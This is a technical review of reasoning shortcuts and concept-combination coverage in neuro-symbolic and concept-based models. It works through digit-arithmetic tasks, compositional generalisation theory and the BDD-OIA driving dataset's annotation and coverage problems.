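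In *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, Xu (2026) examined individual mistakes instead of whole groundings. Across ten training runs on each of several digit-arithmetic tasks, the networks misread digits but still gave the correct label in 94 cases. In all 94, the label was a product with zero as a factor, which stays correct however the network reads the other digit. Twelve other labels also allowed such mistakes but had none. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 played the role of zero, the mistakes occurred with 7 instead.

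Xu then estimated how many such cases would arise if each network misread digits independently at its own error rates. The simulated mistakes fell on the same label, so the rule alone explains where they occur. But the networks made 9.4 such mistakes per run, compared with an estimate of 6.2, so their mistakes were not independent and left the label intact more often than chance would predict.

No published experiment appears to vary the frequency of one distinguishing combination while holding everything else fixed. The studies above change which combinations are present, how common single digits are, or the sample size. It is therefore unknown how rare a combination can become before it stops affecting what the model learns, even for digit addition. One could test this by adding 0 + 2 to MNAdd-Half at different frequencies.

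### What more data and reweighting can fix

When the combination that would reveal a shortcut is rare but present in the data, the problem is largely ordinary class imbalance, which engineers treat by collecting more data or giving rare examples more weight. A million frames in the same proportions as the driving example would contain about 2,000 lone pedestrians. The silent output would still score 99.8%, but the network would have far more exceptions to learn from and would find them harder to memorise.

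Reweighting changes the score. If all four combinations had equal total weight, the silent output would get 25% of the weighted labels wrong. Each of the original 20 frames would then count as much as 125 average ones, so the model could still memorise them. Someone also has to find those frames. Balancing stop and go labels isn't enough, because lone pedestrians would still make up less than 1% of the stops. Giving more weight to frames that the model gets wrong would pick out the lone-pedestrian frames, but also mislabelled ones.

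Wang and colleagues rebalance without concept annotations. They estimate how common each digit is from the labels (under the maximum rule, the share of label 0 is the square of the share of zeros) and push the network's predictions towards those frequencies during training. This raised accuracy from 84% to 96% for the maximum of three balanced digits, but left it at 60% for five. The estimate assumes the digits are drawn independently and recovers only the frequencies of single values, so it wouldn't measure how often pedestrians appear without red lights.

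Neither remedy removes a shortcut that has no distinguishing combination, such as the swap of red lights and pedestrians. In experiments by He and Li, concept error stayed high as the sample grew on tasks with much disagreement between solutions. They bound the remaining error by the fraction of classes on which the solutions disagree. For sums modulo 9, the solutions disagree on the digits 0 and 9, so the bound is 20%. But the bound doesn't weight classes by frequency, so if half of all images showed a 0 or a 9, the error could reach 50%. Reweighting might still change which grounding that fits the data a network finds, as the modulo results suggest, but it can't make the intended one score better than the others.

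The remedies also fail when a distinguishing combination exists but has probability zero in the source of the data. If pedestrians in the filmed town never cross without a red light, then $p = 0$ for that combination. The probability of missing it in $n$ samples, $(1-p)^n$, is therefore 1 for every $n$, and there are no frames of it to reweight.

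## Combinations never seen in training

Training labels carry no information about a combination that never occurs in the training data. A network trained only on pedestrians at red lights may still recognise a pedestrian at a green light, but this depends on how it generalises to new scenes. Failing to generalise differs from learning the wrong concepts in familiar scenes, although the formal definition of a reasoning shortcut covers both.

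### Errors on the support and errors outside it

In the town where pedestrians appear only at red lights, the support is {(0,0), (1,0), (1,1)}. If the extractor can represent every remapping, 36 remappings fit the data, and 35 of them are shortcuts. Of the shortcuts, 32 get a concept wrong on at least one training combination. The other three ground every training combination correctly and are wrong only on (0,1), a pedestrian with no red light. If the extractor outputs (0,0) for that scene, the car drives on. If it outputs (1,0) or (1,1), the car stops, but the record of its reasoning wrongly includes a red light.

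Marconato and colleagues note in their overview that when the training data cover every combination of concepts, errors can occur only on the support, because no combination lies outside it. Those errors can persist when several combinations share a label, which is why a model can still swap red lights and pedestrians.

A low concept risk on the training distribution doesn't exclude errors outside the support either. The risk is an average over the true combinations, weighted by frequency:

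$$R_C = \sum_{g} p(g)\, r(g)$$

Here $p(g)$ is the frequency of the combination $g$ and $r(g)$ is the average concept error on its images. A missing combination has $p(g) = 0$, so its error drops out of the sum, however large it is. An extractor can miss every lone pedestrian and still have a concept risk of 0. A test set from the same town also has no lone pedestrians, so it can't reveal the fault even with every concept annotated. If the car moves to a town where lone pedestrians make up 5% of frames, the share of frames with a concept error rises from 0 to 5%.

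### Reading each concept the same way

A correct grounding extends to new combinations if the extractor's output for each concept depends only on the true value of that concept:

$$\alpha(g_1, \dots, g_k) = (a_1(g_1), \dots, a_k(g_k))$$

If such an extractor is correct on every training combination, it gives the correct output for every value that occurs in training. That output stays the same when the other concepts change, so the extractor is also correct on unseen combinations of those values. Marginal coverage is enough for this step, although it is far from enough to determine the grounding.

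With digits, engineers can enforce the condition by cutting the image in half, but they can't divide a street scene this way. Giving the network a separate output for each concept isn't enough, because every output still receives the whole image. In the town above, the network could learn to turn on the pedestrian output only when a pedestrian and a red light are both present. This would match every training image, even if annotators had marked all the concepts, because no training image shows a pedestrian without a red light. The output would then stay off when a pedestrian appears without a red light.

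*A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) makes the broader point that, in general, training cannot distinguish solutions that extend to new combinations from solutions that don't, and that the chance of reaching a correct one falls quickly as the number of unseen combinations grows. It adds that, in a special case, networks are biased towards outputs they saw in training. In the town above, such a bias would favour the three wrong outputs for a lone pedestrian over the right one.

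The condition also has a geometric version. Many image models turn an image into a vector and then apply a linear classifier to the vector for each concept. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, ask what the vectors must look like if classifiers trained on a few combinations are to work on all of them. For yes/no concepts and standard training, they prove that the vector of a combination must be a sum with one term per concept:

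$$z_c = u_{1,c_1} + u_{2,c_2} + \dots + u_{k,c_k}$$

Adding a pedestrian to the scene then shifts the vector by the same amount whether or not there is a red light. The shift for a pedestrian must also be at right angles to the shift for a red light.

The proof assumes that the classifiers give identical probabilities, not just correct answers, whichever permitted set of combinations they were trained on. (With two concepts, a permitted set is any three of the four combinations.) The paper calls this assumption an idealisation. A network could get every new combination right without meeting it, so it might not have exactly this geometry.

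### A support condition for extrapolation

Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, prove a positive result with an exact condition on the support. They assume that every training image comes with its concept values, so the result concerns only errors outside the support. They also assume that the images of each combination follow an *additive energy distribution*:

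$$p(x \mid g) = \frac{1}{Z(g)} \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{k} E_i(x, g_i)\Big)$$

The energy $E_i(x, g_i)$ measures how badly the image $x$ fits the value $g_i$ of concept $i$, and $Z(g)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Each concept has its own energy, which doesn't depend on the values of the other concepts.

To state the condition, write a combination $g$ as a list $\sigma(g)$ of zeros and ones, with one place for every possible value of every concept. For the driving task, the places are "no red light", "red light", "no pedestrian" and "pedestrian", so $\sigma(0,1) = (1,0,0,1)$. The *discrete affine hull* of the support is the set of all combinations that are weighted sums of training combinations, where the weights add up to 1 and may be negative:

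$$\text{DAff}(\text{supp}(G)) = \Big\{ g : \sigma(g) = \sum_{s \in \text{supp}(G)} w_s\, \sigma(s),\ \sum_s w_s = 1 \Big\}$$

If a model of the same additive form matches the true distribution of images for every training combination, it also does so for every combination in the hull. Mahajan and colleagues prove that this is not guaranteed outside the hull.

The lone pedestrian is in the hull of the three combinations from the town:

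$$\sigma(0,1) = \sigma(0,0) - \sigma(1,0) + \sigma(1,1)$$

The energies combine in the same way, so the model can extrapolate to pedestrians without red lights from empty roads, red lights alone, and red lights with pedestrians. But if red lights and pedestrians always occur together or not at all, the hull contains no new combinations.

For two concepts, the condition is easy to check with a graph that has a node for each value of each concept and an edge for each combination in the data. A missing combination is in the hull exactly when a chain of edges connects its two values. Any three of the four driving combinations form a connected graph, but (0,0) and (1,1) alone leave two separate pieces.

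The number of combinations required grows slowly. For twenty yes/no concepts, 21 of the roughly one million combinations are enough: the one in which every concept is absent and the twenty in which exactly one is present. Random combinations also work, but more of them are needed. For five concepts with 100 values each, the theorem's bound is about 19,000 random draws for a 90% chance that the hull contains all ten billion combinations.

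The guarantee has a demanding requirement, that every image have some probability, however tiny, under every combination. The model must also get these probabilities right, even for images that look like the missing combination. The first requirement contradicts the theory of reasoning shortcuts, which assumes that each image belongs to exactly one combination, so the two theories can't be combined directly.

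The method derived from the theorem trains an additive classifier, then corrects it for combinations that never appeared in training. An ordinary classifier over combinations would learn to give them zero probability. Mahajan and colleagues tested the method on several data sets, including Waterbirds, which has photographs of waterbirds and landbirds against water or land. They left each of the four combinations out of training in turn and measured the lowest test accuracy among the four. Ordinary training averaged 43.0%, the best earlier method 75.5% and the new method 78.7%. With all four combinations in training, they scored 62.3%, 88.7% and 86.0% respectively. Unlike the other two methods, ordinary training used no background labels, which probably explains much of its deficit. On a much larger data set with 360 combinations, the new method's lead over the best earlier method was within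 the noise (40.3% against 36.7%).

### Testing image models on held-out combinations

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, tested image networks on combinations held out of training. Each task has two concepts, such as the colour and identity of a handwritten digit, and each concept has $n$ values. The training set contains $k$ combinations for each value, so it covers $n \times k$ of the $n^2$ combinations, and the test uses the rest. They trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, from scratch with labels for both concepts. To measure the best performance each network could reach, they selected the version that scored highest on the test combinations.

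With $n=3$ and $k=2$, the networks were trained on six of the nine combinations and scored close to 100% on them. On the other three, digit recognition fell by about 78%. In every data set, recognition of at least one concept fell much less, by 3% to 17%, so the networks seem to rely on whichever concept is easier to see.

Six of the nine combinations always form a connected graph when each value appears in two of them, so the three missing combinations are in the hull. If the images fit the additive model, the training data therefore contained enough information to identify the missing combinations. An ordinary network lacks the additive form that would let it use that information.

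The researchers also increased the number of training images fourfold without adding combinations, and accuracy on unseen combinations remained 60% to 80% lower than on seen ones. They conclude that more data of the same kind isn't enough. But this test used $k=1$, where each colour occurs with only one digit. A network can get both the colour and the digit right in training by looking at colour alone, and more images of the same three combinations can't correct this. A fourfold increase with $k=2$ would have been a fairer test of whether more data helps.

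Networks did improve when they saw more combinations. When they saw between a quarter and three quarters of all combinations, they scored 60% to 80% on the unseen ones, and above three quarters they passed 90% on most data sets. As coverage grew, their internal vectors also came closer to being sums of one term per concept. Uselis and colleagues prove that if the vectors are exactly such sums, and the terms are linearly independent apart from one unavoidable overlap, two combinations per value are enough to train a perfect linear classifier. Those combinations also have to be well chosen. If red and blue occur only on squares and circles, and green and yellow only on stars and hearts, every value appears in two combinations, but the data can't show whether colour or shape accounts for the difference between the two groups.

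Networks pretrained on large image collections did better than those trained from scratch, but they too improved as the number of combinations grew. In the 2026 paper, Uselis and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the vectors of such pretrained models, using 10% of all combinations, and tested them on another 10%. Sums of one term per concept explained 40% to 60% of the variation in the vectors, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. Models in which these sums explained more of the variation also scored better on unseen combinations. This fits the theory, but it is a correlation across models that differ in many other ways.

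All these networks were trained on the correct concept values. A neuro-symbolic extractor that learns from labels alone has the same difficulty with new combinations, and it may also assign the wrong concept values to combinations that were in its training data.

### When the network also learns the rule

Many concept-based models learn the rule together with the concepts, rather than using a rule engineers wrote in advance. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* calls the resulting failures *joint reasoning shortcuts*. In these failures, the learned concepts and rule together fit every training label but differ from the intended ones by more than a reordering or renaming of the concepts.

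In the paper's main example, the task is to predict whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd (label 1) or even (label 0). The intended concepts are the digits, $c_1$ and $c_2$, and the intended rule is $(c_1 + c_2) \bmod 2$. The training set contains every pair of digits except those with an even digit first and an odd digit second.

Suppose the extractor learns only whether each digit is odd, and the rule subtracts the second result from the first:

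$$\hat\alpha(g) = g \bmod 2, \qquad \hat\beta(c_1, c_2) = c_1 - c_2$$

| First and second digit | Learned concepts | Output of the wrong rule | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| even, even | (0,0) | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
| odd, odd | (1,1) | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 |
| odd, even | (1,0) | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 |
| even, odd (missing) | (0,1) | 0 − 1 = −1 | 1 |

The wrong rule fits all three kinds of training pair, but on the missing kind it outputs −1, which isn't a valid label. A rule layer that can output only 0 and 1 can make an equivalent mistake by outputting 1 only if the first digit is odd and the second is even.

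With the intended rule, these wrong concepts would still give the correct label for the missing pairs, since $(0 + 1) \bmod 2 = 1$. The label error therefore comes from the rule, and correct concepts wouldn't prevent it. A network that classifies every digit correctly can still learn the rule $(c_1 \bmod 2) - (c_2 \bmod 2)$, which also fits the training pairs and fails on the missing ones. If the rule is a free table with an entry of 0 or 1 for each pair of digits, the training labels leave 25 of its 100 entries undetermined, and only one of the $2^{25}$ (about 34 million) ways to fill them is correct.

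The same thing can happen in the town where pedestrians appear only at red lights. Even if the car has learned its concepts perfectly, the rule "stop if and only if there is a red light" fits all the footage. A car that learns this rule will drive at a pedestrian it has correctly detected when the light isn't red.

The researchers trained a concept bottleneck model, a network that first predicts concepts and then derives the label from them with a learned rule layer. They varied the digit annotations and the *knowledge supervision*, which trains the rule layer directly on true digits and their labels. The same classifier read each digit separately. The table gives F1 scores, with 1 as the maximum. The last column gives the learned rule's score when it received the true digits instead of the network's predicted concepts.

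| Digit annotations | Knowledge supervision | Labels, training kinds of pair | Labels, missing kind | Rule alone, missing kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| none | full | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| full | none | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| full | full | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.69 |

Every missing pair has an odd sum, so a score of 0.01 means that the network classified nearly all of them as even, which is much worse than random guessing. A rule that outputs "odd" only when the first number is odd and the second is even would produce this result.

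Full digit annotation raised the score on missing pairs only to 0.40. All ten digits occur in both positions in the training data, so a classifier that reads digits separately should also read them correctly in the missing pairs. The errors seem to come from the rule, which scored only 0.31 when tested alone on the true digits. Concept supervision therefore taught the network the intended meaning of the digits but not the intended rule.

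Knowledge supervision alone did not improve the labels of missing pairs, because the network's concepts were not tied to the digits on which the rule layer was trained. With both kinds of help, the label score reached 0.97. The rule alone scored only 0.69, and its score varied a lot between runs, so the authors conclude that even this network had not learned the intended rule.

It is unclear from the paper's main text whether knowledge supervision included the missing kind of pair. If it did, the rule layer was given the correct label for each combination missing from the images, so the success shows only that a complete table of examples can fill that gap. Otherwise, the layer generalised to 25 pairs absent from its training data, which would be a stronger result.

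Joint reasoning shortcuts also occur when the training data cover every combination, and then appear as errors on combinations seen in training. In a separate test with every kind of pair in the training data, the same type of model scored 0.90 on the labels of the parity task but only 0.09 on the digits and 0.54 on the rule. When the label was the sum, which allows no joint shortcuts if all pairs are present, the model scored at least 0.98 on the labels, the digits and the rule.

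## Driving data: pedestrians, red lights and the BDD-OIA dataset

The standard driving data set in this research is BDD-OIA, and the running example of pedestrians and red lights is a simplified version of it. Researchers who use handwritten digits know the true concepts in every image and choose which combinations to include, but they have neither advantage with street footage.

Networks trained on BDD-OIA without concept annotations learn poor concepts, for reasons that are easy to confuse. Training can mislead them because the rule gives pedestrians and red lights the same consequence, and because the footage lacks most combinations of concepts. The annotators also recorded why a car should stop rather than what was on the road, which mainly distorts the scores researchers use to judge the networks.

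### What the data set contains

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles*, built BDD-OIA from BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 driving videos. To get difficult scenes, they kept only the 22,924 five-second clips with at least five pedestrians or cyclists and more than five vehicles. Crowd workers marked which of four actions were possible in each clip and chose the reasons from a list of 21. Networks normally see only the last frame of each clip, so the dataset provides 16,082 images for training, 2,270 for validation and 4,572 for testing.

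The 21 reasons serve as the concepts:

| Action | Concepts |
|---|---|
| Move forward | green light, following traffic, clear road |
| Stop or slow down | red light, traffic sign, and four kinds of obstacle (car, person, rider, other) |
| Turn or change lane to the left | in favour: left-turn lane, light allows it, car ahead is turning left; against: no lane, obstacle, solid line |
| Turn or change lane to the right | the same six for the right |

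A clip can be labelled with several actions, since a driver may be free to go straight on or turn. Xu and colleagues also tried labels taken from motion sensors, which record what the driver did. Only 205 of the 11,236 training images were then labelled as turns. Such labels depend on where the driver wanted to go, which no rule can derive from the concepts in a photograph.

Marconato and colleagues supplied a logical rule for the data set in 2023. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, quote parts of it, which amount to the following:

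$$\text{green} \lor \text{follow} \lor \text{clear} \rightarrow \text{forward}, \qquad \text{person} \lor \text{red} \rightarrow \text{stop}$$

$$\text{red} \rightarrow \neg\,\text{green}, \qquad \text{clear} \leftrightarrow \neg(\text{car} \lor \text{person} \lor \text{rider} \lor \text{other})$$

(Their paper omits the brackets from the last formula, which doesn't make sense without them.) The natural rule for turns is that a car may turn if at least one reason for turning holds and no reason against it does.

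### Two million combinations, sixteen thousand frames

Twenty-one yes/no concepts have $2^{21}$ = 2,097,152 combinations, about 130 for every training frame. Many of them cannot occur. Of the 512 combinations of the nine concepts for moving forward and stopping, 192 remain if a light cannot be both red and green and the road is clear exactly when it has no obstacle. On each side of the car, 48 of the 64 combinations remain if an obstacle cannot stand in a lane that does not exist. A car also cannot be in a left-turn lane and a right-turn lane at once. Together, these exclusions leave 331,776 combinations, or about 21 per frame. Only a much stricter list would bring the number below 16,082, the number of training frames.

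The data also has fewer distinct scenes than frames. In *Improving Explainable Object-induced Model through Uncertainty for Automated Vehicles*, Ling, Wan and colleagues (2024) removed duplicates and images with missing or empty annotations, which left only 7,946 training images.

So full coverage is out of reach, but this matters less than it seems to. Even full coverage would achieve little for an extractor that can represent every remapping, because the average label class contains more than 27,000 combinations if moving forward and stopping exclude each other, which leaves at most 12 different labels. An extractor that reads each concept separately needs far fewer combinations. So does the additive model of Mahajan and colleagues, for which 22 well-chosen combinations would be enough if every concept were annotated correctly. The important question is therefore which combinations occur,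 and the ratio of 130 to 1 gives little information about that.

### A rule that treats different causes alike

The case against the rule is the most certain of the three because it doesn't depend on data. Bortolotti and colleagues call a rule *ambiguous* if it allows shortcuts even under full coverage, and they classify the BDD-OIA rule as ambiguous. As in the two-concept stop task, a network can mistake pedestrians for red lights and still get every label right.

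For example, if the car must stop for each of the four kinds of obstacle, the rules above use them only as a group, so an extractor can swap their meanings in any way. That gives 4! = 24 groundings that no amount of footage can distinguish.

The rule that a light can't be red and green at once could in principle distinguish the red-light concept from the pedestrian concept. Suppose an extractor has swapped the two but recognises green lights. When a pedestrian steps out at a green light, it reports both a red light and a green light, which the rule forbids. However, the rules as quoted also forbid the correct reading of this scene, since the green light requires the car to move forward and the pedestrian requires it to stop. The same conflict arises at a red light on an empty road, where the clear road requires the car to move forward and the red light requires it to stop. Any working version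 of the rules has to resolve this conflict. If stopping takes priority, frames of pedestrians at green lights are evidence against the swap, at least for an extractor that reads each concept separately.

### Which combinations the frames show

Whether BDD-OIA contains enough lone pedestrians depends on how often pedestrians and red lights occur together. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Andolfi and Giunchiglia give a table of which concepts occur together. They publish only each concept's frequency, and those tables also have a problem.

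Ling and colleagues' cleaned version has 11,300 images, all taken from the original 22,924, so no concept should appear in more images than it does in the original. But they count 1,477 images with no lane on the left, while Xu and colleagues count 150. Their counts are also higher for obstacles on the left (2,397 against 666), a solid line on the left (2,464 against 316) and the left-turn lane (260 against 154). Andolfi and Giunchiglia's counts are generally about 70% of Xu and colleagues', but the two papers swap left and right for six of the turning concepts.

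Most likely, someone attached the names to the counts in the wrong order. If the correct order puts the four obstacles before the light and the sign, and the reasons for turning before the reasons against, all of Ling and colleagues' counts fit within the original ones. This is an inference from the numbers, and none of the papers mentions it. The table shows what it would mean for the concepts about moving forward and stopping.

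| All clips | Training frames | Share of training frames | Published name | Likely name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,805 | 5,478 | 34.1% | green light | following traffic |
| 3,489 | 2,448 | 15.2% | following traffic | clear road |
| 4,838 | 3,422 | 21.3% | clear road | green light |
| 5,381 | 3,766 | 23.4% | red light | obstacle: car |
| 1,539 | 1,095 | 6.8% | traffic sign | obstacle: person |
| 233 | 171 | 1.1% | obstacle: car | obstacle: rider |
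| 163 | 116 | 0.7% | obstacle: person | obstacle: other |
| 5,255 | 3,703 | 23.0% | obstacle: rider | red light |
| 455 | 329 | 2.0% | obstacle: other | traffic sign |

The contradictions concern only the turning concepts, so the last column is less certain than the claim that some names are wrong. It is still more plausible than the published names, which imply that the obstacle was a car in 1% of frames and a cyclist in 23%. That is unlikely in city scenes with almost 12 vehicles per image. If researchers used the published order to score networks, they compared some outputs with the annotations of a different concept. The frequency tables alone can't show whether anyone did this.

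Under either reading, about 3,700 training frames have a red light as a reason to stop. A person is a reason to stop in 116 frames under the published names and in 1,095 under the likely ones. From these totals alone, anywhere from none to all of the frames with a person could also have a red light. One of Andolfi and Giunchiglia's photographs shows pedestrians as the only reason to stop, so such cases do occur, though they may be rare. In the batches of 128 frames that Andolfi and Giunchiglia used, a person would be a reason to stop in fewer than one frame per batch on average under the published names, and in about nine under the likely ones.

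Combinations of several uncommon concepts are almost certainly missing from the training data. The two rarest concepts appear in 100 and 115 frames, so if they were independent, they would occur together in 0.7 frames on average.

The six reasons for stopping were marked 13,026 times across the 10,432 clips with the action "stop", an average of 1.25 reasons per clip. This average doesn't depend on the names, because the same six counts belong to stopping in either order. If every such clip has at least one reason, no more than a quarter have two or more, which seems low for busy streets. Either red lights and obstacles seldom occur together, or annotators often marked only the first good reason they noticed.

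### Reasons for the action instead of objects in view

Andolfi and Giunchiglia found examples of the second explanation. They show two frames in which pedestrians cross the street in front of the car. In one, the pedestrians are the only reason to stop, and the annotation includes them. The other frame also has a red light, and its annotation leaves the pedestrians out.

This follows from the purpose of the data set. Xu and colleagues were interested in *action-inducing* objects, those whose changes should make the car act, and deliberately ignored pedestrians on the pavement. "Pedestrian" can therefore mean that a pedestrian is visible, that one is in the car's way, or that one is the annotator's reason for stopping. The images contain eight pedestrians on average, so a pedestrian is probably visible in most frames. One is the annotator's reason for stopping in at most 7% of frames, whichever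 names are right. The rule depends on whether a pedestrian is in the car's way. The share of frames where this is true lies between the other two, but nobody has annotated which frames they are.

The annotations often break the clear-road clause, under which every frame shows either a clear road or at least one of the four obstacles. The counts for "clear road" and the four obstacles add up to 7,741 under the published names and 7,596 under the likely ones. So in at least 51% of the 16,080 training frames in Andolfi and Giunchiglia's table, annotators marked neither a clear road nor any of the obstacles. An extractor can't both satisfy the clause and match the annotations in those frames.

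Other errors come from the choice of frame. Annotators watched the clip, but the network sees only its last image. In one of Andolfi and Giunchiglia's examples, the annotation gives a rider as the reason to stop, but the rider is already far away in the last frame. This violates the theory's assumption that the true concepts can be recovered from the input. *VLMs Guided Interpretable Decision Making for Autonomous Driving* (2025) shows an image annotated "traffic light is green" with no traffic light visible. The light may have been visible earlier in the clip, but the same mismatch would occur if the annotator had chosen "following traffic" and someone later misread that label as "traffic light is green". Andolfi and Giunchiglia also found images labeled both "move forward" and "stop".

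Two photographs are too few to establish how often annotators left out a pedestrian at a red light, but the effect on scores could be large. In the earlier example of 10,000 frames, 980 show a pedestrian at a red light and 20 show a pedestrian without one. Suppose annotators recorded a pedestrian only in those 20. A perfect pedestrian detector would then have 20 correct detections and 980 apparent false alarms, for an F1 score of 0.04 out of 1. An output that fires only for pedestrians without a red light would get a perfect score, although it misses 98% of the pedestrians.

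The omissions affect any measure of coverage based on the concept annotations. Frames whose true combination is (1,1) would count as (1,0), so red lights and pedestrians would seem to occur together less often than they do. A network that learns only from actions and the rule is unaffected, because it never sees the annotations.

### What trained networks learned

Xu and colleagues trained a network directly on the annotated reasons, to predict actions and reasons together. It used an object detector to find the objects in the scene and a second module to select the ten most relevant. The network's scores give a rough upper limit for what to expect. Its F1 score averaged 0.72 over the four actions but only 0.21 over the 21 reasons, or 0.42 for the reasons if all predictions are pooled. The reasons are therefore hard to predict even with full supervision, partly because some are so rare.

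Their other tests show how much the network relied on context. With only features of the whole scene, it scored 0.419 on the reasons, compared with 0.422 for the full model and 0.351 with only features of individual objects. A network that can predict "pedestrian" from the general look of a street may be responding to whatever usually accompanies pedestrians, such as a crossing with traffic lights. The annotated reasons did help with the actions, since the average action score fell from 0.72 to 0.63 without them. Most of that loss was in turns, which are rarer.

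Andolfi and Giunchiglia tested how well DeepProbLog learns the concepts from actions and the rule. An object detector, pretrained on other images and then trained on BDD100K, helped turn each frame into a list of 2,048 numbers, and a separate small network predicted each of the 21 concepts from that list. They compared this baseline with versions that also received concept annotations for 126 images, less than 1% of the training set. One version trained on those images first, and another used them as extra supervision throughout. Their own method uses prototypes, classifying each frame by its similarity to annotated examples. They averaged all results over ten runs.

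| Method | Action accuracy | Action F1 | Concept accuracy | Concept F1 | Concept collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, no concept annotations | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.82 |
| trained on the 126 images first | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| supervised on them throughout | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| prototypes | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.35 |

*Concept collapse* is high when an extractor gives the same output to scenes whose true concepts differ. The baseline shows the pattern expected of a shortcut. Its action score of 0.61 is close to the 0.63 of Xu and colleagues' network without reasons, but its concept F1 is only 0.08 and its collapse is 0.82. An extractor that uses a few outputs to cover many different causes would produce scores like these.

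The concept errors don't prove that the network learned a shortcut in the strict sense, because it gets 77% of actions right on test images and may not have fitted its training data either. Some of the errors may be ordinary failures to recognise things in a photograph, and others may come from the annotations.

Concept accuracy is not very useful here. Frames have 2.5 annotated reasons on average, so an extractor that marked every concept absent would be about 88% accurate if the test frames are like the training frames. All four methods are less accurate than that. The two most accurate were trained on the same 126 images, and most of their training examples for each concept were negative.

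Prototypes doubled the baseline's concept F1 and more than halved its collapse, but the improvement in F1 is smaller than the reported spread of the scores, which is about 0.15. Action accuracy also fell to 0.63. By the published counts, a system that predicted only "forward" for every frame would get about 0.64. Andolfi and Giunchiglia attribute the fall to imbalanced data, because the baselines gain accuracy by often predicting that a concept is absent. A conflict between the annotations and the rule could also contribute. If more than half the frames break the clear-road clause, an extractor that moves closer to the annotations moves further from what the rule requires.

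They then varied how many frames with only action labels the networks received in addition to the 126 with concept annotations. As that number grew, the concept F1 of ordinary DeepProbLog fell sharply and its collapse rose, while the prototype version stayed about the same. One would expect this if the labels and the rule favor outputs that merge several causes, since each new frame adds to that pressure and reduces the share of annotated examples.

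The same method did far better on synthetic tasks. With one annotated image per digit, prototypes raised DeepProbLog's concept F1 on the even-and-odd digit task from 0.04 to 0.96. The method can evidently prevent shortcuts when the annotations are correct and every image shows its concepts clearly. Its score of 0.16 on BDD-OIA may be due as much to the data as to the method, but there is no way to separate the two on BDD-OIA, because the annotations are the only available measure of the concepts.

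### A synthetic street with known contents

Bortolotti and colleagues included BDD-OIA in their benchmark suite and added a synthetic counterpart, SDD-OIA, which uses computer-generated 3D traffic scenes. The task is again to predict whether the car may go, stop, turn left or turn right. BDD-OIA is the only task in the suite without a program that generates new data from a configuration file, because its scenes come from real streets and missing ones can't be produced on demand. With SDD-OIA, users can set the contents of the training and test sets separately.

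When a program generates the scenes, the annotations can record every pedestrian it places, whether or not there is a red light, so a perfect detector gets a perfect score. This removes one of the three sources of confusion and lets researchers study the other two one at a time. They could train the same network on several sets of equal size, one with all combinations of red lights and pedestrians, one without lone pedestrians, and others in which lone pedestrians make up 1% or 0.1% of the scenes. Any difference in the concepts the network learns would then come from coverage. Errors that remained under full coverage would have to come from the rule or the network. With BDD-OIA, by contrast, changing the selection of frames also changes the weather, the streets and the quality of the annotations.

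A generator also lets us turn the earlier ambulance example into a test. In an emergency, the ambulance must stop if and only if there is a pedestrian, so its action depends only on the "pedestrian" output. The table applies this test to four of the faulty extractors described earlier, with errors in bold.

| True (red light, pedestrian) | Correct action in an emergency | Swap | Merger | "Pedestrian" never fires | Both outputs fire for pedestrians |
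|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | go | go | go | go | go |
| (0,1) | stop | **go** | **go** | **go** | stop |
| (1,0) | go | **stop** | go | go | go |
| (1,1) | stop | stop | **go** | **go** | stop |

If the test contains the four combinations in equal numbers, the first three extractors each get half the actions wrong. The pattern of errors is more informative than the score. If an ambulance waits at a red light on an empty crossing, its extractor has probably swapped the two concepts. If it drives at pedestrians but never waits without reason, its "pedestrian" output misses them. An extractor whose outputs both fire for pedestrians passes the emergency test, because that test doesn't require it to recognise red lights. It would fail on ordinary scenes with a red light and no pedestrian.

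The same test would be misleading on BDD-OIA because it would have to derive the correct emergency action from the concept annotations, which sometimes omit pedestrians at red lights. In those frames, the test would treat "go" as the correct action, so it would pass an ambulance that drove at the pedestrians and fail one that stopped for them.

Bortolotti and colleagues conclude from experiments across the whole suite that obtaining high-quality concepts is far from solved, for neuro-symbolic systems and ordinary neural networks alike. They class the rule of SDD-OIA as ambiguous too, so the intended grounding would not be the only one that fits even if the generator filled every gap in the data. Results from generated scenes also may not carry over to photographs. Xu and colleagues note that driving systems trained on synthetic data tend to do worse on real roads. Users choose the frequencies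 in SDD-OIA, so they can test what happens when lone pedestrians are rare, but they need real footage to find out how rare lone pedestrians are.

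## Repairing coverage: what to collect, annotate or add to the rule

Training cannot rule out a wrong grounding if the data contain none of the combinations that distinguish it from the correct one. Engineers can either collect one of those combinations or change what the network has to get right, so that a combination they already have becomes distinguishing. New constraints, second tasks and concept annotations all work in the second way, so their effect also depends on which combinations the data contain.

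### Choosing which scenes to film

Let $R$ be the set of shortcuts that fit the current data. Some of them, such as the swap, give the right label on every combination, and no footage can remove those. For the others, engineers need the smallest set $T$ of new combinations that contains at least one distinguishing combination for each:

$$\min |T| \quad \text{subject to} \quad T \cap D(\alpha) \neq \emptyset \ \text{ for every } \alpha \in R \text{ with } D(\alpha) \neq \emptyset$$

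Finding the smallest set of combinations that rules out every shortcut is a hitting set problem. It is NP-hard, so large cases usually call for a greedy method, which repeatedly adds the combination that rules out the most remaining shortcuts.

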